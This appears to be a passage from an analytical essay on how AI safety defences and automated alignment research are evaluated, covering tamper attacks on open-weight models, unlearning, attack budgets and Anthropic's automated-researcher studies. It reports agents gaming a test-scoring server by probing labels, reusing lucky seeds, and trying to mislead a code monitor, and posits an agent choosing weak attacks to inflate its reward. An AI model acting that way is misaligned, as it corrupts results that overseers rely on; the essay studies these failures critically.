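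*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reran three of those attacks with the original code, five times each with different random seeds. It measured success by the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing gets 25%. In the original tests, two of the attacks had recovered nothing and the third had reached about 45%. In the reruns, each attack's best run exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

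The original figures fell within the range of the reruns, so the developers had reported what they saw. But an attacker can run the attack five times and keep the best result. New seeds were enough to reverse the conclusion here, but they don't fix a comparison with an undertuned baseline.

TAR also reduced the model's accuracy on a set of school-level mathematics problems from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the model often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. Attacks rarely succeed on a model that can't answer anything, so a test of a defence also has to measure whether the model is still useful.

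Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) later tested more defences in *A Few Steps Further*. They applied six defences to four models, then trained each defended model on harmful examples at three learning rates. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after training, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

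"More harmful than at release" is an easy test to meet, and the smallest increase was only 0.02. A defence called VAA kept one model, Zephyr, below 0.07 throughout, though the defended model was much less capable from the start. Each run used a single seed, and the TAR reruns suggest that is too few to judge any one defence firmly.

Methods for making a model forget specific information have a similar problem. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that the main benchmarks use direct questions and so may greatly overestimate how much a model has forgotten. *REBEL* (2026) used an adaptive search on models meant to have forgotten facts about invented authors. It recovered 60% of the information from a model treated with one method, but only 8.25% from a model treated with another, up from 1.75% in a simpler test. The stronger attack lowered every method's result and also revealed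 a large difference between them.

Some safeguards may last longer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so there was less for an attacker to recover. These models appeared to resist a greater amount of hostile training than researchers had tried in earlier work, although differences in models and data make that comparison rough.

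### What a low attack success rate would teach an agent

Suppose a research agent invents defences, chooses the attack that tests them, and is rewarded for a low attack success rate. In an invented example, each attempt at a harmful request has a 3% chance of getting past an undefended model. The agent finds a defence that halves this to 1.5%. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

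1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

where p is the chance for a single attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Undefended | Defended | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 7% | 7 points |
| 46 | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 17 points |

At 100 attempts, the defence lowers the attack's success rate by 17 points. Cutting the test from 100 attempts to 5 lowers it by another 71 points without improving the defence.

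The designer could reward the reduction instead, so that an attack too weak to break the undefended model would earn the agent little. The agent would then do best by allowing 46 attempts, which makes the same defence look most effective. It could do even better with an attack that works well on the undefended model but that the defence was built to block. Many of the fixed benchmarks that Nasr and colleagues criticise could serve this purpose.

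The problem remains even if the agent can't choose the attack, because a constant weak attack, unlike a constant weak baseline, does not cancel out in GRPO. If defence X lets through 2% of known attacks and 96% of adaptive ones, and defence Y lets through 20% of known attacks and 60% of adaptive ones, training on the known attacks would reinforce X, the worse defence.

The closest experiment is in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tuned the hyperparameters of two defences against a deliberately weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and few harmful examples. In the best case, the Booster defence on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness after the weakened attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences, tuned or not. The experiment didn't involve an agent, but the search kept the settings that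 did best against the weak attack, which a reward would also favour.

### Who should run the attack?

A fixed attack suite is the counterpart of a frozen baseline. It takes few resources to run, every defence faces the same test, and the agent can't weaken it. But the agent may learn to block those attacks but no others. The designer can keep some attacks hidden from the agent. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), this tests whether a defence generalises within a stated range of attacks. A new attack on the finished defence is still needed to test whether the weak spot has just moved.

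TamperBench is partway between the two. Hossain and colleagues fixed nine kinds of attack but tuned each one separately for every model, with 40 trials. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For each of the 21 models they tested, including five with added defences, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. This tuning prevents an agent from benefiting from an undertuned attack, but it can't make up for a kind of attack missing from the list.

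A second option is an attacker with its own reward, similar to the independent tuner for baselines:

R(attacker) = attack success rate

R(agent) = −(attack success rate)

The attacker should move last and have a full description of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used GRPO to train language models as roughly this kind of attacker, and these succeeded 98% of the time against one jailbreak defence and 100% against another. But they trained only the attacker and kept the defences fixed.

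This takes more work than tuning a shared baseline, because every new defence needs its own attack. If the attacker gets the same compute budget as the agent, the total compute doubles. The agent also gets an undeserved reward when the attacker is weak or unlucky, since a failed attack doesn't prove that the defence is sound.

The attacker may learn to fool the grader instead of the defence. Nasr and colleagues warn that the models used to grade attacks can be fooled in this way, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. In training, each attack wrongly graded as a success would penalise a defence that had worked.

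Human testers are still valuable. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On a selected subset, the participants collectively succeeded in 100% of cases, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The human figure is the best result from a large crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better than the search. Automated attackers have probably improved since then.

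The prizes came to $500 per challenge, which is affordable for testing a finished defence but not for the thousands of attempts in a training run. People are more useful for auditing the automated attacker. If they easily break defences that it could not, the agent's rewards have been too high, and the designer can add their successful attacks to the automated attacker's starting material.

### How much should the attacker be allowed to spend?

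Ehghaghi and colleagues object that real attackers have limited budgets and will give up if an attack costs more than it is worth. A defence that eventually fails can still be useful if it makes attacks expensive. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, so their results can't show whether any of the 12 defences is useful in this way.

Researchers can answer part of the objection by stating the attacker's budget. Qi and colleagues compare this to the way safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. This is a modest claim, but a buyer can use it and another tester can check it. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly asks researchers to report the number of attempts and whether the attack was adapted. These details also matter for the jailbreak benchmarks that Anthropic's research agents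 used.

The unit used to measure an attack's budget can change the result. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts how many times each attack queries the target model. With five queries per request to a Llama model, an attack called TAP succeeded 60.5% of the time and a simpler one, Best-of-N, 43.5%. With 100 queries, Best-of-N succeeded 96.0% of the time and TAP 91.5%. Queries are a sensible unit for a model behind a company's website, because the company can limit or ban a suspicious user.

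Nobody can enforce a limit on an attacker's budget for an open-weight model, because the attacker chooses it after the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that thousands of steps of further training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Zloczower and colleagues cite an older guideline that few plausible attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. It also recommends checking that doubling the iterations doesn't make the attack more successful.

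Even with a well-chosen compute budget, an attack may use the computation inefficiently. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation different attacks needed to break a model on half of the harmful requests. For one version of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, GCG needed about 504 trillion operations and JailBroken about 26 trillion, roughly a twentieth as much. A modern graphics processor can do either in seconds. The computation used by any one attack is therefore only an upper limit on the amount needed to break the model, because a more efficient attack may exist.

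If an agent were rewarded for making attacks require more resources and could also choose the attack, it would have a reason to pick GCG. The designer should therefore set the attack budget and let someone who benefits from a successful attack decide how to use it.

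## Did Anthropic's automated alignment researchers beat a fair baseline?

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers beat a fair baseline in one of two studies, at least on small models. The agents beat published methods that two researchers had spent a week tuning, though the agents had many more hours and could check their test scores as often as they liked. The other study measured improvement over a model with no extra training and did not include a tuned published method. In both studies, the scores guided a search and did not change the agents' own weights.

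### A weak teacher and a stronger student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents. The weak model, with half a billion parameters, labeled which of two chat replies was better and made many mistakes. A model with 4 billion parameters then had to learn to judge replies well from these flawed labels.

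The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR). The gap runs from the teacher's test score to a ceiling, which is the student's score after training on correct labels, and PGR is the fraction of that gap the student closes. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a student that scored 64.6% would have a PGR of 0.23, and one that scored 79.4% would have a PGR of 0.97.

A PGR above 0 means only that the student did better than its teacher, so Wen and colleagues measured existing methods on the same scale.

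### A week of tuning and 800 agent-hours

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods. One method trains the student on all the weak labels, and another uses only the labels the teacher is confident about. The best of the four reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97.

| | Human baseline | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2 | 9 |
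| Hours | about 112 (assumed) | 800 |
| Cost | about $16,800 (assumed), without computing | about $18,000, with computing |
| Task | Tune four published methods | Find any method that works |
| Starting code | Published methods | The humans' versions of those methods |
| Scored submissions | Not reported | Unlimited |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The total of 112 hours is based on both authors working eight hours on each of the seven days. The cost is based on $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its later study. On these assumptions, the agents had about seven times as many hours as the two authors for a similar amount of money.

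More tuning of the same methods probably can't explain the gap. If seven times the hours allowed 350 random settings instead of 50, the expected best score would rise by only about 0.7 standard deviations. For that rise to add 0.74 to PGR, the standard deviation of PGR across settings would have to be more than 1, which is the whole distance from the teacher to the ceiling.

The agents' freedom to change the method probably mattered more. Wen and colleagues say that the agents "outperform human researchers", but the two authors were tuning existing methods rather than trying to invent new ones, so the result is better evidence about the methods than about whether agents or humans are better at research.

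The baseline also seems to have had room for improvement. One of the agents' simpler methods trains the student on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all the examples at half the learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68, although it closely resembles the human baseline that used only confident labels. The second stage may help a lot, or the baseline may have needed more work. Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combines the predictions of 16 training runs. Averaging several runs often improves ordinary methods too, so a stricter comparison would also give the baseline 16 runs.

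### Unlimited scores from the test set

The agents never had the test labels, but they could send predictions to a server any number of times, and it returned the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set "essentially" a validation set.

Agents exploited the server in two ways. In one, they trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models. In the other, they took the five examples they were least sure about, changed one answer at a time and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label.

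Limiting submissions did not help much. The agents stopped using the tricks only under very strict limits, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, they rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

On the study's mathematics and coding tasks, agents found ways to avoid the teacher altogether. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In coding, an agent could run the program and see whether it worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the researchers detected and disqualified entries that did this. They also used the chat data for the main search because it was harder to exploit.

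### Two new datasets and a production model

Tests on other data are the best check on whether the 0.97 came from overfitting. Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' ideas from the chat task on mathematics and coding, allowing new hyperparameters but no changes to the methods.

The best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline's PGR on coding. The second idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied on the student's own judgments before training, which were much weaker for code.

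These results make it unlikely that luck on the chat test explains most of the best idea's gain. But they come from the same small setting, and Wen and colleagues don't report how much the ideas were tuned on the new datasets.

The production trial was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied one idea to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

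The Decoder's news article *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* emphasises this failure and the agents' attempts to game the evaluation. Like Anthropic's summary, it describes the trial as a test of the best method. But according to the technical write-up, the trial used a method that estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct. This method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, so by that account nobody has tried the 0.97 method in production.

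The method needs the production model's own preferences, and Wen and colleagues suspect they extracted these poorly. They tried only the simplest way, which was to ask the model for a one-letter choice. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the agents' ideas help a production model, and only weak evidence that they can't.

### Ten alignment failures, measured from an untrained model

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each of ten problems, such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for ways to train the problem out of a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

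Each problem had three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark is the closed fraction, another normalised score, where 0 is the model's result before the agents trained it and 1 is a perfect result. On one hallucination benchmark the model started at 0.577 out of 1, so a method that raised its result to 0.746 would close 40% of the gap.

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) of the closed fractions. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores 0. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

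A positive score means that a method is better than doing nothing, but an existing method run with its published settings might also score well above 0. For example, one of the human proposals in the study cites a 2025 experiment in which a published method raised a small Gemma model's rate of avoiding sycophancy from 48.9% to about 62%. That would be a closed fraction of about 26%, the same as the agents' best result for sycophancy. The model and the tests were different, so this doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

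The report and its appendices don't compare the agents' methods with a tuned published method. This matters because the agents mostly improved published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. The closed fraction doesn't separate what that method could already do from what the agents added.

The closest thing to a tuned baseline is a set of searches on sycophancy in which agents could use only certain kinds of training.

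| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a penalty for differing from a copy of the original model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Each search covered at least 150 methods, so ordinary fine-tuning had a fair chance, and it did much worse. But the unrestricted agents could also use other published techniques, so the table doesn't show how their results compare with the best of those. Chen and colleagues ran each restricted search only once, on one model, and did not test the best method it found on the hidden benchmark.

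### Thirty human ideas, one attempt each

For the study's other baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten problems. The researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal for each idea. Chen and colleagues then wrote the code and trained the model with three random seeds. The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas.

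The table gives the best results for the seven problems that the human ideas covered. The human scores include ideas that failed the study's check for lost abilities.

| Problem | Human ideas | Best human score | Agents' methods | Best agent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 163 | 82% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 152 | 67% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 162 | 41% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 221 | 26% |
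| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 151 | 79% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 44 | 96% |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 170 | 60% |

The agents beat the humans in every row, but the agents had 1,063 methods and the humans had 30 ideas. Chen and colleagues write that "we do not treat this as a direct comparison", because the humans could not iterate. They add that the agents' score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

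The geometric mean also put the humans at a disadvantage, because a good idea scores 0 if performance on one benchmark gets slightly worse. An agent could see which benchmark had failed and fix the problem in its next attempt, but for a human idea the 0 was final.

On deception, Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead look larger by comparing their average best result over several runs, 85%, with the average of all six human ideas, 20%. The best human idea closed 68%, so comparing best with best reduces the lead from 65 points to 14.

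The human ideas did much better when agents could develop them as they had developed their own. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, which suggests that much of the agents' advantage came from repeated attempts, not from better first ideas. The agents could abandon the human idea, though, so some runs in the two groups may have ended up with similar methods.

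The agents had a smaller budget in dollars. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the graphics processors. A single human idea that took all eight hours cost $1,200. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, or 32 agent-hours. Someone funding this kind of work could reasonably prefer the agents, even though the contest provides little evidence of how well people would do with the same number of attempts.

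The report also appeared under the title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), without the word "reliably". Both versions acknowledge that the participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, because researchers at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive.

### Which doubts the safeguards remove

Chen and colleagues took much more care to prevent cheating than the researchers in the April study did. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and a separate program tested it, so the agents could not find the labels one answer at a time. A monitor read the code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The agents also had to describe each method before seeing its results, so they could not invent a justification afterwards.

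A later review of all 1,601 methods flagged 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor. Some methods fell into more than one of these categories. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

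Each problem also had a benchmark hidden from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten of these. The selected methods kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly did better than the untrained model in Petri, an audit in which another AI model invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour. Overfitting to the visible benchmarks therefore can't explain all of the improvement.

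Testing on a single hidden benchmark can still fail to show that a method works only narrowly. In a side experiment, agents optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the hidden one, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. The main study avoided this particular failure by scoring methods on those benchmarks too.

The audit also suggests that choosing the top method out of 150 sometimes gained little. Its scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each problem, so they leave open whether the benefit really levels off.

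The check for lost abilities was fairly loose, usually passing a model unless its score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. With about 150 attempts, agents had many opportunities to find a method that stayed just inside the limit, while each human idea had only one chance.

The jailbreak benchmarks cover three styles of attack, and the hidden test and the audit add new ones. The study doesn't report testing the finished defence against an attacker that kept adapting to it, so the 67% doesn't measure resistance to adaptive attacks.

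None of these safeguards changes the zero point. They make it more likely that the agents' methods beat an untrained model for legitimate reasons, but they can't show that the methods beat a tuned, published method.

### A comparison with Anthropic's own training

One experiment in the August report does include a strong existing method for comparison, Anthropic's own training. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. Over about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

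The agent therefore came close to the existing method but did not beat it. It used about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the early version had already received some alignment-related training, so the result did not come from those examples alone.

The 65% is also probably a little too high, because the agent used the same audit to choose its best solution. Anthropic's full training presumably had many aims that the audit doesn't measure. Auditing both models on problems that weren't used in the agent's search would better show how close they are.
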